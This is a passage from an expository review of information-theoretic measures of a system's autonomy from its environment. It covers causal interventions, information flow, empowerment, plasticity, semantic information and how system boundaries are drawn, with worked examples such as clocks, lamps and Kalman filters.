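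### Learning agents during training

In 2022, Ingel and colleagues used the decomposition to follow software agents through training in the grid world with food and the task with the partly hidden pattern. They calculated the parts with Bertschinger and Rauh's definition and got qualitatively similar results when they checked them with a definition that allows negative parts.

In the grid world, redundancy and NTIC rose with training. When food rarely vanished, U(S) ended at zero, as in the matched clock. Ingel and colleagues are cautious about calling this a model, because they used the agent's destination as its state, and the redundancy may show only that this destination agreed with the food's location.

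In the pattern task, they trained 30 agents at each of 11 probabilities of hiding the pattern and compared redundancy with the agents' success throughout training. They also tested the agents with noise that replaced a visible symbol with a different one in 20% of cases, and compared success in this test with U(S) in the original task.

| Probability that the pattern is hidden | Correlation of R with success | Correlation of U(S) with success under noise |
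|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Redundancy correlates strongly with success only when the pattern is usually hidden, so that the agent has to track it in memory. However, each correlation pools many stages of training, so two quantities that both rise during training would be correlated even if nothing else connected them.

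The evidence on noise is weaker. Ingel and colleagues take the correlation of 0.36 as some support for the idea that agents with more unique information rely on memory and so withstand faulty observations. But at that setting the pattern is visible only a tenth of the time, so the noise affects about 2% of steps and hardly tests the agents. The estimates are also rough, because each comes from 600 recorded steps, while 15 memory states and six environment states allow 1,350 combinations of present and next states. Mutual information tends to be overestimated from so few steps.

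Synergy was close to zero in the pattern task, and NTIC almost equalled R in the grid world. When synergy is negligible, U(S) is nearly the same as A and R is nearly the same as NTIC, so the decomposition mostly confirmed the results of the older measures in these experiments. The decomposition would matter more for agents whose next state depends on combinations of memory and observation.

Recent studies of learning agents have applied an extension of the decomposition to a different division, between an agent's parts and the whole. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) measured how much information a network's hidden units jointly carry about their future beyond what they carry separately. Across six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft, this quantity early in training predicted the final reward better than standard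 measures of the network's activity. In *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026), by contrast, the total amount of this joint information was lower in trained agents than in untrained ones, mainly because the whole's information about the future of its parts fell to about a third of its untrained level.

Neither result shows how far the environment determines an agent's behaviour, since both divisions lie inside the agent. Both results also depend on heavy simplification. The number of parts in a decomposition grows so fast with the number of sources that a full calculation is intractable for six or more, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). Pigozzi and Levin divided their networks' 64 hidden units into two groups and averaged within each.

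## Intervening instead of observing

In the decomposition, the copy of an alternating lamp and the perfectly matched clock each have 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else. Their records are the same, so no other measure based on those records could distinguish them either. We have to change the lamp to find out which of them depends on it.

### Setting the lamp by a coin

Suppose a lamp alternates between 0 and 1, and two devices next to it have two states each. The copier's next state is the lamp's current state, so it always shows the lamp's previous state. The clock switches state at every step by its own mechanism and starts opposite to the lamp, so it always shows the opposite of the lamp's state. As long as the lamp alternates, its previous state is the opposite of its present one, so both devices display the same sequence. Both have A* = 1 bit, A = 0 and nC = 0.

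Now we disconnect the lamp from the mechanism that makes it alternate and toss a fair coin at every step to decide its state. Six steps might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (set by the coin) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The clock keeps alternating. Someone who knows only the lamp's state is now uncertain by 1 bit about the clock's next state. Knowing the clock's current state removes that uncertainty, so the clock's A rises from 0 to 1 bit. The copier repeats the coin's results one step late. Its current state no longer helps predict its next one, so its A* falls from 1 bit to 0, while its nC rises from 0 to 1 bit.

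An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it. To intervene on the environment in the step-by-step picture, we discard the environment's table of probabilities and choose its states ourselves, but keep the system's table. While the lamp alternated, its state always corresponded to the clock's, so an observer could use either one in place of the other. Setting the lamp by coin toss breaks this link without affecting the clock.

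The same intervention resolves the comparison at the harbour. If engineers could set the state of the tide at random at every step, the tide clock's A would rise from 0 to 2 bits, while the second clock's would stay at 1.58 bits. The remaining difference comes only from the number of marks on the two dials.

### Causal autonomy

The 2008 article *Autonomy* uses this idea when system and environment influence each other. Its causal version of A*, as described in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, sets the system's present state at random, choosing each state as often as it normally occurs, and measures how much information that state provides about its next state. A also has a causal version, and if we know the mechanisms, we can calculate both without an experiment.

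Four of the mechanisms described earlier produced the same record, in which system and environment alternate together. The causal version of A* distinguishes these mechanisms. The last column shows how much information the chosen state provides about the system's state two steps later.

| Mechanism | Observed A*, in bits | Causal A*, in bits | Causal A* over two steps, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
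| Two separate clocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Environment leads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| System leads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each follows the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the two separate clocks, we no longer have to choose between A and A*. Whatever state we put the system in, its next state is the opposite, so it gets the full bit.

When the system and its environment each follow the other, the answer depends on how long we wait, because the system determines its own later state only through the environment. If we also set the environment at the intermediate step, this influence disappears. The same applies to the cook who writes tomorrow's dish on a blackboard. If a stranger changes the board overnight, she cooks a different dish, so in the morning she looks no more autonomous than the copier. Intervening on her choice the evening before would show that the dish comes from her. Even if we know all the mechanisms,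 we still have to decide whether an influence that passes through the environment counts as the system's own.

Causal autonomy does not solve some of the older problems. The rusty weathervane, which turns at only one step in two hundred, has a causal A* of 0.955 bits, the same as its observed A*. If we turn the vane by hand, it stays where we put it until a gust comes, so its current state does cause its next one. Joint effects also remain a problem, as the 2008 article acknowledges, because neither side causes them alone.

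### Information flow

Two years earlier, Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had based a general measure of information flow on interventions. They compare measuring this flow to tracing a river, where hydrologists add a dye that doesn't normally occur in the water and look for it downstream. Random noise could serve as the dye in a network, but adding a little of it doesn't reveal how much information flows in the undisturbed network, because amounts of information, unlike amounts of water, don't add up. They therefore define the flow by replacing observed probabilities with those that would hold if we set the variables ourselves.

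For the influence of a system's state on its next state, with the environment held at chosen values, the formula is

Σ p(e) Σ p(s) Σ p(s′ | set s, set e) log₂ [ p(s′ | set s, set e) / p(s′ | set e) ],

where s′ is the next state and p(s′ | set e) is the average over all values of s. The formula has the same form as conditional mutual information. If the next state has the same probabilities whatever s we choose, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is zero. For the clock beside the lamp, the flow from its own state is 1 bit and the flow from the lamp is 0. For the copier, these values are reversed.

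Ay and Polani use a similar pair to criticise transfer entropy, the version of nC that uses histories. Two variables begin in opposite states, and each copies the other at every step. They swap values forever, and transfer entropy is zero because each variable's past already predicts its future. Yet information passes between them, and the flow is 1 bit. If each variable instead inverts its own state, the record is the same but the flow is zero.

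Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, shows how this failure develops gradually. His environment takes the opposite of its own present state, and the system also takes the opposite of the environment's present state, each with the same reliability. From his formulas we can calculate the inflow for an observer and the causal flow from environment to system:

| Reliability | Inflow nC, in bits | Causal flow, in bits |
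|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

As the environment's control becomes more reliable, nC, the measure of outside influence, first rises and then falls back to zero when that control is complete. It falls because the system and the environment both react to the same earlier state and agree more and more often, so an observer who sees the system can infer the state of the environment.

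Ay proposes a causal measure that keeps the observed frequencies and, unlike many interventional measures, still satisfies a chain rule. It merges two states of one input if the mechanism responds to both in the same way, whatever the other input is. The copier responds the same way to both of its own states, so they merge into one, which can't carry information. All the credit goes to the lamp, whichever side we consider first. But with the light switch that a coin flips, neither input has states that we can merge, and the full bit still goes to whichever side we consider last.

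Holding a variable fixed can also increase a flow. Suppose an office sends every message, a 0 or a 1, along two wires, and a bell at the other end rings if the two copies differ. The wires make no errors, so the bell never rings. No observer could find a connection between the messages and the bell. But if we hold one wire at 0, the bell rings whenever the office sends a 1. In Ay and Polani's version, the flow from sender to receiver is 1 bit once we fix one of the intermediate copies.

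In another of their examples, a receiver gets two copies of a bit and reproduces the first. A second receiver does the same when the copies agree, but tosses a coin when they don't. The copies always agree, so the two receivers always behave the same way. Yet the flow from the first copy, with the other one fixed, is 1 bit for the first receiver and 0.31 bits for the second. If we measure autonomy this way, a system's score can depend on what it would do in situations that never arise. That is reasonable if autonomy is a disposition, like fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. It is less attractive if we only want to know what determines the system's actual behaviour.

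### Observed and causal measures in evolved networks

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* contains the most extensive test of these measures. It compares Albantakis's evolved networks, which suited the test because they all learned to follow the path but had different wiring. Each network could use up to four internal units, and evolution determined which units were connected and how each one responded. Among the 97 successful networks, those that encountered only symbols with a fixed meaning had an average of 1.9 connected internal units, and the others had 3.4.

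For each network, Albantakis calculated A and A* from its recorded activity, and causal versions from its complete table of transition probabilities. Her causal versions differ from those of 2008 in one respect. She set the networks to all possible states equally often, not in proportion to how often the states occurred in the task. (With this change, causal A* has a name of its own, effective information.)

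| Measures compared | Correlation across the 97 networks |
|---|---|
| A and A* | 0.85 |
| A and causal A | 0.70 |
| A* and causal A* | 0.78 |
| Causal A and causal A* | 0.93 |

All four measures agree fairly well, but the correlations make the agreement look stronger than it is. The measure A hardly varied among networks that had evolved for the same task, so its correlation with any other measure mainly reflects that both were higher where the task required memory. The highest correlation, between causal A and causal A*, is unsurprising given their definitions. If a network's sensors take random values, causal A with a one-step history is identical to causal A*, and the version in the comparison differs only in using four steps.

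The disagreement within tasks is more informative, because causal A varied considerably even among networks that solved the same task equally well. Observed A therefore mostly measured what the task demanded, while causal A also measured how each network met that demand. Albantakis concludes that two systems with the same behaviour can differ widely in autonomy if we assess autonomy by mechanisms. This conclusion depends partly on putting a network into all its states equally often, including states it may never enter while following a path. The causal values were also higher than the observed ones, partly because the chosen states had more entropy.

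Other measures agreed with none of these. One traces the causes of each motor action and calculates what share of the responsibility belongs to the internal units rather than the sensors. It varied greatly within every task and did not correlate with the other proposed measures of autonomy. Another, integrated information (Φ), measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Φ is zero for any network without feedback between its units, and such networks evolved in all three conditions. It had no clear relation to nC or NTIC, which can have similar values for a unified system and for two unconnected modules treated as one. So the measures don't seem to estimate the same quantity. Albantakis sorts them into measures of self-determination, closure, and agency, meaning how far a system's actions come from within.

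### A tracker that corrects its errors

Intervening restores the matched clock's bit, but only because the clock doesn't detect its own errors. A radio-controlled clock has two states, and its environment alternates between the same two and broadcasts its current state. At each step, the clock receives the signal with probability c and moves to the environment's next state. Otherwise it switches by its own mechanism. In normal running the clock is always right, so the recorded states are the same for every c. To measure the flow from the clock's state to its next state, we set the clock and the environment independently by coin toss.

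If the two agree, the clock's next state is the same whether or not it picks up the signal. If they disagree, it corrects itself with probability c. The flow is therefore h((1 + c)/2) − ½h(c), where h is the binary entropy used earlier.

| Probability of picking up the signal | Flow from the clock's own state, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 |

The clock with the highest score would never detect its own errors. The clock that corrects every error immediately scores zero, like the copier, even though it predicts what the environment will do next and the copier doesn't. So the tide clock puzzle returns, because a system that keeps itself accurate looks as if its environment controlled it.

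The tracker's knowledge is in its rule, which turns the signal for 0 into state 1 and the signal for 1 into state 0. Changing the clock's state doesn't change this rule, so intervening on the state can't reveal the knowledge. Similarly, Simon's ant got no credit for its rules because they never varied.

A clock that obeys every signal is arguably under outside control, but its score still depends on which interventions we include and how often we make them. Suppose this clock falls back on its own mechanism whenever there is no signal. If we silence the broadcast in half of the trials, the clock's current state determines its next one in those trials, and the average flow is 0.5 bits. If we instead weight the trials by how often each situation normally occurs, the flow is zero again, because the broadcast never stops in normal running.

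### How much weight a new reading deserves

Most trackers have imperfect sensors, and for them it would be a mistake to correct every apparent error completely. The Kalman filter, a standard method of estimation in engineering, calculates how large the correction should be. Suppose the water level in a tank rises or falls by a random amount every hour, and a gauge shows the level with some random error. The filter combines its previous estimate with the new reading:

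new estimate = (1 − K) × previous estimate + K × reading.

The weight K depends on how uncertain the previous estimate is compared with the reading. We measure both by the variance, the average squared error. Let the gauge's error have a variance of 1, let the hourly change in the level have a variance of q, and let P be the variance of the estimate's error just before a reading. The best weight is K = P/(P + 1). After the reading, the error variance falls to P/(P + 1), and during the next hour the moving water adds q. Once the filter has settled down, P is the same every hour, so

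P = P/(P + 1) + q, which simplifies to P² = q(P + 1).

| Variance of the hourly change (q) | P | Weight of the new reading (K) | Weight of the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

Suppose someone secretly adds 10 cm to the filter's estimate. After seven readings, about 0.1 mm of this error remains in the restless tank and about 5 cm in the calm tank. The filter's present state therefore has a lasting influence on its future in the calm tank, but hardly any in the restless one.

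Both filters have a correct model of their tank and make the best possible use of it. The only difference is how well each tank's past predicts its present. A model lets a system rely less on its input only where the environment is regular. In an environment that keeps changing unpredictably, a system with the best model follows its input closely. A regular environment can also change. If the water also rose by exactly 3 cm every hour, the filter would add 3 cm to its estimate each time, and its weights would stay the same, because only the unpredictable part of the change affects them.

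However, the weights depend on the ratio between the two variances, so an inaccurate gauge has the same effect as a calm tank. If the hourly change has a variance of 1 and the gauge's error a variance of 100, K is again 0.095. With a perfect gauge, K is 1 for any tank whose level changes unpredictably, and the filter becomes the tracker that corrects every error at once. Damaging a system's sensors could therefore make it more independent of its input, but it would be strange to say that this gave it autonomy.

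### Knowledge that keeps a system in existence

Some measures avoid this result because they quantify something different. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) ask how much of a system's information about its environment the system needs to persist. They call this part semantic information because it means something for the system itself. A trader's information about tomorrow's share prices is useful too, but only relative to a goal that an outsider attributes to the trader. They want a definition that doesn't depend on such a goal or on the system's evolutionary history.

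They intervene by scrambling the correlation between system and environment while leaving each of them as it was. In one of their examples, birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If we move each bird to a randomly chosen forest, the birds and the forests are unchanged, but the memories no longer match the hiding places, and more birds die within the year. The value of the information is the difference between how well the birds persist with and without this scrambling.

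To measure persistence for any physical system, they use the entropy of the system's state, with low entropy counting as high viability. A bird's matter can be arranged in far fewer ways when the bird is alive than when it has decayed. Rocks also stay in a low-entropy state for a long time, but swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble any sooner, so the value of their information is very low. The value is also very low for a hurricane over an hour, because moving it to another place with a warm ocean and cool air above it wouldn't make it break up sooner in that time. The value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, which would live longer without that information.

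The amount of semantic information is the least correlation that we can leave in place without reducing viability. Suppose a bird has hidden its food in one of four equally likely trees, and also remembers which of two equally common kinds of moss grows there. It can search only one tree before it starves, and the moss doesn't affect its survival. The bird has 3 bits of information about its surroundings. We can scramble its memory of the moss without harm, but not its memory of the tree, so 2 of the 3 bits are semantic. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this ratio, here two thirds, the system's semantic efficiency.

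This measure doesn't penalise a system for matching its environment. The bird's memory allows anyone who knows where the food is to predict where the bird will go, which lowers its A, but the same match gives the bird 2 bits of semantic information. The tide clock has none, because it would last just as long in a harbour where it showed the wrong tide. That seems a sensible way to separate the bird from the clock. But if the harbour master threw out any clock that disagreed with the tide, the clock's match with the tide would be necessary for its survival, and it would apparently have 2 bits of semantic information, even though its mechanism was the same.

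The result also depends on the period we choose. Over one minute, the birds would survive the scrambling as easily as the rocks. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish stored semantic information, such as what the birds remember at the start, from observed semantic information, which a system acquires along the way, as when a bacterium detects the direction of food. They base the observed kind on transfer entropy, so it seems to share the weakness Ay describes, and it might be zero for a system that lives by following a perfectly regular signal.

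### Options that a system doesn't use

Empowerment depends only on what a system could bring about, not on what it knows or actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensations. Channel capacity, a concept from telecommunication theory, is the largest mutual information between input and output over all possible ways of choosing the input. Here the input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is the agent's sensor reading after the last of them. An agent with a hundred actions has an empowerment of zero if they all lead to the same sensation, and 1 bit if they let it reliably bring about either of two sensations.

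An agent on an empty grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and it can sense its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 different squares. Its empowerment is the logarithm of this number, or 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. Klyubin and colleagues then place a box on the grid. If the box can't move, it blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment falls as low as 5.86 bits near it. If the agent can push the box and perceive where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, empowerment is the same as on the empty grid.

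Because empowerment is a maximum over possible actions, it doesn't fall when the actual ones are predictable. Dennett's mouse runs to the right, away from the cat and towards the cheese, and everyone who sees the scene knows that it will. But it could run to the left, and would notice the difference if it did, so its one-step empowerment is 1 bit all the same. A better model of the scene makes the mouse easier to predict and leaves its options untouched. (A predator can remove them. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all actions of a dead agent as having the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.)

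The disadvantage of empowerment is that it doesn't depend on who chooses the actions. A toy car that a child steers by remote control has the same empowerment as an identical car that steers itself. Capdepuy, who extended the measure in 2011, accepts that empowerment ignores an agent's actual controller because it measures what the agent could do. Empowerment therefore measures something an autonomous system needs in order to have alternatives, but not whether the system is autonomous.

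### Being influenced and having influence

A measure of options in the world says nothing about how the world influences the agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call the latter capacity plasticity and measure it with the same tools. Their basic quantity is directed information. At each step, we ask how much the observations so far help to predict the agent's present action once its earlier actions are known, and then we add up the answers. This is much like the inflow nC, with actions in place of states. (They generalise it so that the observations and actions can come from different periods.)

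Plasticity is the largest directed information from observations to actions over a chosen set of environments. An agent has none if its actions depend only on its own past actions or on the number of steps elapsed, so the alternating clock has zero plasticity. Every agent has zero plasticity in any single deterministic environment, including the copier beside a lamp that alternates from a known starting state. But if the set includes a lamp that follows a coin, the copier's plasticity is 1 bit per step, while the clock's is still zero. Abel and colleagues connect the choice of environments with interventions, and in this example that choice serves the same purpose as the coin at the beginning.

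The title of their paper refers to a symmetry. The agent turns observations into actions and the environment turns actions into observations, so mathematically we could swap the agent and the environment. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. For example, if Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only what the other does, Alice's influence on Bob is the same as Bob's capacity to respond to Alice.

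For one agent in one environment, plasticity and empowerment limit each other. Abel and colleagues prove a conservation law: over a given period, the influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions add up to the mutual information between the two sequences, given what happened before. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either sequence. If an agent chooses between two actions ten times, its plasticity and empowerment over those steps can't add up to more than 10 bits. If its actions have 7 bits of influence on its observations, its observations can have at most 3 bits of influence on its actions.

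A mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light, illustrates the trade-off. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and a coin flip determines the light, so the mouse can learn something new at every step but has no control. At the other end, the lever determines the light, so the mouse learns nothing that it didn't decide itself. In the rooms between, the lever and the coin each have part of the control. The bound applies only when we measure learning and control over the same period, so an agent can alternate between taking in information and exerting control.

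Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent exactly when it has some plasticity and some empowerment. On this view, openness to outside influence is necessary for agency, although a measure such as nC would count it as heteronomy. The tide clock would not be an agent because it has neither plasticity nor empowerment, and the radio-controlled clock would not be one because it has no effect on what it receives.

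The empowerment in their bound is narrower than Klyubin and colleagues' measure, which doesn't depend on how predictable the mouse is. For a single agent, it measures only the influence of the actions the agent takes, without a maximum over possible actions. If the mouse always runs to the right, its actions have no entropy and can't carry any information to its later sensations. Its empowerment in this narrower sense is zero, while in Klyubin and colleagues' sense it is still 1 bit.

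## What the observer knows and where the system ends

The second clock at the harbour has a conditional autonomy (A) of 1.58 bits because an observer who knows only the present tide can't tell which of its three marks the hand points to. If the observer also learns the hand's starting position and how many steps have passed since, A falls to zero, even though the clock hasn't changed, because the observer can count forward to the hand's next position without looking at the clock.

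### How much of the past the observer knows

The 2008 article *Autonomy* defines A using the environment's history, but doesn't specify how long that history should be. Ingel and colleagues use only the environment's present state, while *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* uses the last four sensor readings. The resulting values of A therefore apply to observers with different knowledge, and we can't compare them directly.

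Let Aₖ be the conditional autonomy for an observer who knows the environment's present state and its k previous states. In their 2014 preprint, Krakauer and colleagues show that

I(next S; S,E) = I(next S; E and its k previous states) + Aₖ.

The left side doesn't depend on k, because earlier states don't help to predict the system's next state once we know the present states of system and environment. A longer history can't reduce the first term on the right, so Aₖ can only fall or stay the same as k grows. It falls by as much as the environment's past helps to predict the system beyond what the environment's present state reveals. The system's memory of past inputs therefore counts towards its autonomy when k = 0, but is attributed to the environment when k is large.

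A deterministic system's next state is a fixed function of its present state and input. An observer who knows the starting state and every input since can compute the next state by applying this function step by step. A is therefore zero for any such system, whether it is a doorbell or a chess computer. If the observer knows all the inputs but not the starting state, A can't exceed the entropy of that state.

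The light switch flipped by a coin shows what A still measures. The table compares a perfect switch with a faulty one, which has a 1% chance of ending up in the wrong position at each step. The first two rows assume a random starting position.

| What the observer knows | A of the perfect switch, in bits | A of the faulty switch, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The present toss | 1 | 0.92 |
| All tosses, but not the starting position | 1 | 0.92 |
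| All tosses and the starting position, 10 steps ago | 0 | 0.39 |
| All tosses and the starting position, 100 steps ago | 0 | 0.91 |

If an observer has a complete record of the tosses, the perfect switch's bit comes entirely from the observer not knowing its starting position. If the observer also knows the starting position, only the faulty switch has any A left, and this comes from past faults that still affect its position. People don't usually mean an unknown starting position or accumulated faults when they talk about self-government.

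This result applies only to an observer who has a complete record and knows the system's rule. For that observer, A is zero for every deterministic system, so it can't distinguish an organism from a doorbell if organisms are deterministic. But we have neither the record nor the rule for animals, and A does distinguish systems for observers with less knowledge, so the result need not refute the measure. For these observers, the way A falls as k grows shows how far back the environment's influence reaches, which is hundreds of steps for the rusty weathervane and more than four for Albantakis's networks in the tasks with variable symbols.

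The argument rules out treating A as the amount of self-determination in a system, though it doesn't show that A is useless. A measures how much an observer with a particular record would gain by looking inside the system. A value of A has no definite meaning unless we state what that record contains. For example, the ideal learner's A after the same hundred tosses was either zero or 4.36 bits, depending on the observer's record.

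### Finding the boundary

The measures also require us to decide which variables belong to the system, which is hard in some biological cases. The ants in a colony are physically separate, and most workers don't reproduce. A virus has its own genome and evolves, but can't replicate without the machinery of a host cell. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want a procedure for finding individuals from measurements alone, which visitors to another planet could use with little idea of what life there looks like.

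Their procedure starts by treating some of the measured variables as the system S and the rest as its environment. We then move a group of variables, ΔS, from the environment into the system and recalculate the measures. If autonomy rises and the inflow (nC) falls, we have reason to think that ΔS belongs to the individual. We continue until adding more variables brings no improvement.

Autonomy alone isn't enough to guide this search. For the enlarged system, self-prediction becomes

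new A* = A* + I(next ΔS; S | next S) + I(next S, next ΔS; ΔS | S).

Both added terms are conditional mutual informations, which can't be negative, so A* never falls when we enlarge the system. Krakauer and colleagues prove the same for A. If we count the tide clock and the second clock as one system, its A* is 2 + 1.58 = 3.58 bits, and every further independent clock would add more. If we searched for the system with the highest autonomy, we would therefore tend to include everything in it.

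When they describe the procedure in words, they say that including an organism's metabolism improves our prediction of its behaviour, whereas including another animal's limbs probably doesn't. The formula doesn't capture this difference, because the A* of the enlarged system also includes how well the other animal's limbs predict themselves. The gain in predicting the original system is only I(next S; ΔS|S), which is part of the inflow. That is why the procedure needs nC as a second criterion:

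new nC = nC − I(next S; ΔS|S) + I(next ΔS; remaining E | S, ΔS, next S).

When we enlarge the system S to include ΔS, a part of its environment, the flow from ΔS to S becomes internal and no longer counts as inflow, but any flow from the remaining environment into ΔS now does. In the light switch example, including the coin reduces the inflow from 1 bit to 0, because nothing outside helps to predict the next toss. If a radio receiver instead flips the switch in response to a random signal from a distant station, including the receiver removes 1 bit of inflow but adds another, because the station provides information about the receiver's next state.

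Adding variables in small groups can also stop the search too early. If two people each toss a coin and the light changes when exactly one coin lands heads, including one of the coins doesn't change A*, A or nC. Including both reduces the inflow from 1 bit to 0. The procedure also leaves out the alternating lamp, even though the lamp drives its copy, because the copy's inflow is already zero and including the lamp can't reduce it.

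Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes a lot, including measurements at a suitable scale. The regularities it looks for may not appear over very short or very long periods. They expect a successful search to give some support to the chosen variables and time scale. They also want an individual to have some way of correcting deviations in its internal state, which helps distinguish living things from other physical processes.

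### Absorbing what the system models

Moving part of the environment into the system has a large effect on A if the system models that part. Suppose we count the tide clock and the tide as one system, with nothing relevant outside. Only four pairs of mark and tide ever occur, so A* is still 2 bits. But the observer can no longer use the tide to predict the system, because the tide is now part of it.

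| System | A*, in bits | A, in bits | nC, in bits | NTIC, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tide clock | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tide clock and tide | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second clock | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Second clock and tide | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0 | 0 |

When the system includes both the clock and the tide, A rises from 0 to 2 bits and non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) falls from 2 bits to 0, although nothing in the harbour has changed. The match between clock and tide is now a relation between two parts of the system, so it no longer counts as modelling something outside it. If the environment still includes the Moon, and the state of the tide can be inferred from the Moon's position, A returns to 0 and NTIC to 2 bits.

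Chang and colleagues describe the extreme case in which the system is the whole universe, so it has no environment to share information with and NTIC is zero. NTIC is also zero if the system is so small that it has only one state. Between these extremes, NTIC can't exceed the information capacity of either the system or the environment. In a 10-bit universe, an 8-bit system can have an NTIC of at most 2 bits. The limit is highest, at 5 bits, when the system and environment are the same size. As the system absorbs more of its surroundings, NTIC must therefore eventually decrease, whereas A never does.

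In all these cases, the system is a fixed list of variables. In his thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Martin Biehl argues that this is too restrictive for things that move or exchange their material. Some methods instead identify structures separately at each moment, but when two similar structures collide, these methods don't show which earlier structure a later one continues. Biehl avoids this problem by treating an entity as a pattern across space and time. Every part of the pattern must make every other part more probable, much as a living organism's parts rarely occur without the rest of it. A soap bubble also meets this criterion, so not every entity is an agent. Applying the criterion to large systems is infeasible without considerable approximation.

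### Coarser and finer descriptions

Even with the boundary fixed, we can describe the system in more or less detail. Suppose a gatehouse has two shifts of five guards that alternate every hour. An office outside draws a name at random from the next shift and writes it on a slip of paper. If we describe the gatehouse by the name of the guard on duty, we can infer the next shift from the present name, so A* is 1 bit. The slip removes the remaining uncertainty about which of that shift's five guards will be on duty, so the inflow is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

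If we describe the gatehouse only by which shift is on duty, A* is still 1 bit, but the inflow is zero, because knowing the slip doesn't help us predict the next shift once we know the present one. This coarser description is therefore informationally closed, although the office still chooses every guard. If we record only that someone is on duty, the description is also closed, but it never changes, so its A* is zero.

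Chang and colleagues argue that nervous systems make use of this effect. An individual neuron can respond differently to the same stimulus from one trial to the next, but the average activity of many neurons is much steadier. A system can therefore have a high NTIC at the level of neural populations even if its individual cells are hard to predict.

Grouping states can also make one process appear to control another. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (Biehl, Salge and Polani, 2014) shows this with a universe of six states. A "sensor" indicates whether the universe is in state 1 or 4, or in one of the other four. A "memory" indicates whether it is in states 1 to 3 or in states 4 to 6. From state 1 or 4, the universe moves at random to one of states 1 to 3. From any other state, it moves at random to one of states 4 to 6. The exact next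 state is unpredictable, but the sensor's present value determines the memory's next value.

Biehl and colleagues call this interaction closure. If X is the state of the universe, Y the sensor and Z the memory, its weaker form requires

I(next Z; X|Y) = 0.

Someone who knows the sensor's value can't predict the memory any better by also knowing the exact state of the universe. For an observer who knows the memory's present value, the sensor adds 0.957 bits of information about the memory's next value. This is the inflow from sensor to memory, which Biehl and colleagues call "apparent control". The sensor doesn't act on the memory, because both are only summaries of the same underlying process. If both grouped the states of that process in the same way, they would be the same variable, and apparent control would be zero. Whether there is a controller at all can therefore depend on how we group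 the states.

### Cutting the connections

Aguilera and Di Paolo doubt that correlations over time can separate a system from its environment, so *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* adapts integrated information theory, which relies on interventions. We divide a group of elements into two parts, replace the signals that cross the division with random noise, and measure how much the group's future changes. We do this for every possible division and keep the smallest change, which is the group's integrated information. If it is zero, we can split the group without changing its behaviour. We then draw the system's boundary around the group with the highest integrated information.

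This method would never group the tide clock with the tide, because no signals pass between them and cutting them apart changes nothing. But two devices that each follow the other would count as one unit, since noise in either connection disrupts their alternation. Integrated information treats the pair as the system, so there is no need to decide which side produces the shared rhythm.

Aguilera and Di Paolo test their version on a model with infinitely many on-off units, each of which tends to take the state most common among the units connected to it. The units form an agent and an environment, and only the agent has internal connections. The results are clearest near the model's critical point, where the units begin to align spontaneously and integrated information grows without limit. If the coupling between agent and environment is 0.8, the agent's internal coupling at the critical point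 is 1.36, and the agent alone has about twice as much integrated information as agent and environment together. If the coupling between agent and environment is 1.2, the internal coupling at the critical point is 0.56, and the two together have about 2.6 times as much integrated information as the agent alone.

So even with interventions, the agent isn't always the most integrated unit. Aguilera and Di Paolo get a similar result when the environment has internal connections and the agent has separate sensor and motor regions. With the stronger outside coupling, the agent is the most integrated unit only if its motor region strongly influences its sensors. They connect this with the idea that an autonomous agent regulates its own coupling with its environment.

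The method's main drawback is that we have to know the mechanism, or be able to cut it and observe what happens. It also requires a lot of computation. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 elements into two groups, and we have to repeat the search for every candidate system. Aguilera and Di Paolo can avoid this search only because all the units within a region of their model are alike. They also simplify the theory by measuring only effects, not causes, and by letting elements outside the group run normally instead of replacing them with noise. It is uncertain how far their results apply to a cell or an animal, which has a finite number of differing parts.

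### Accepting that the answer depends on the observer

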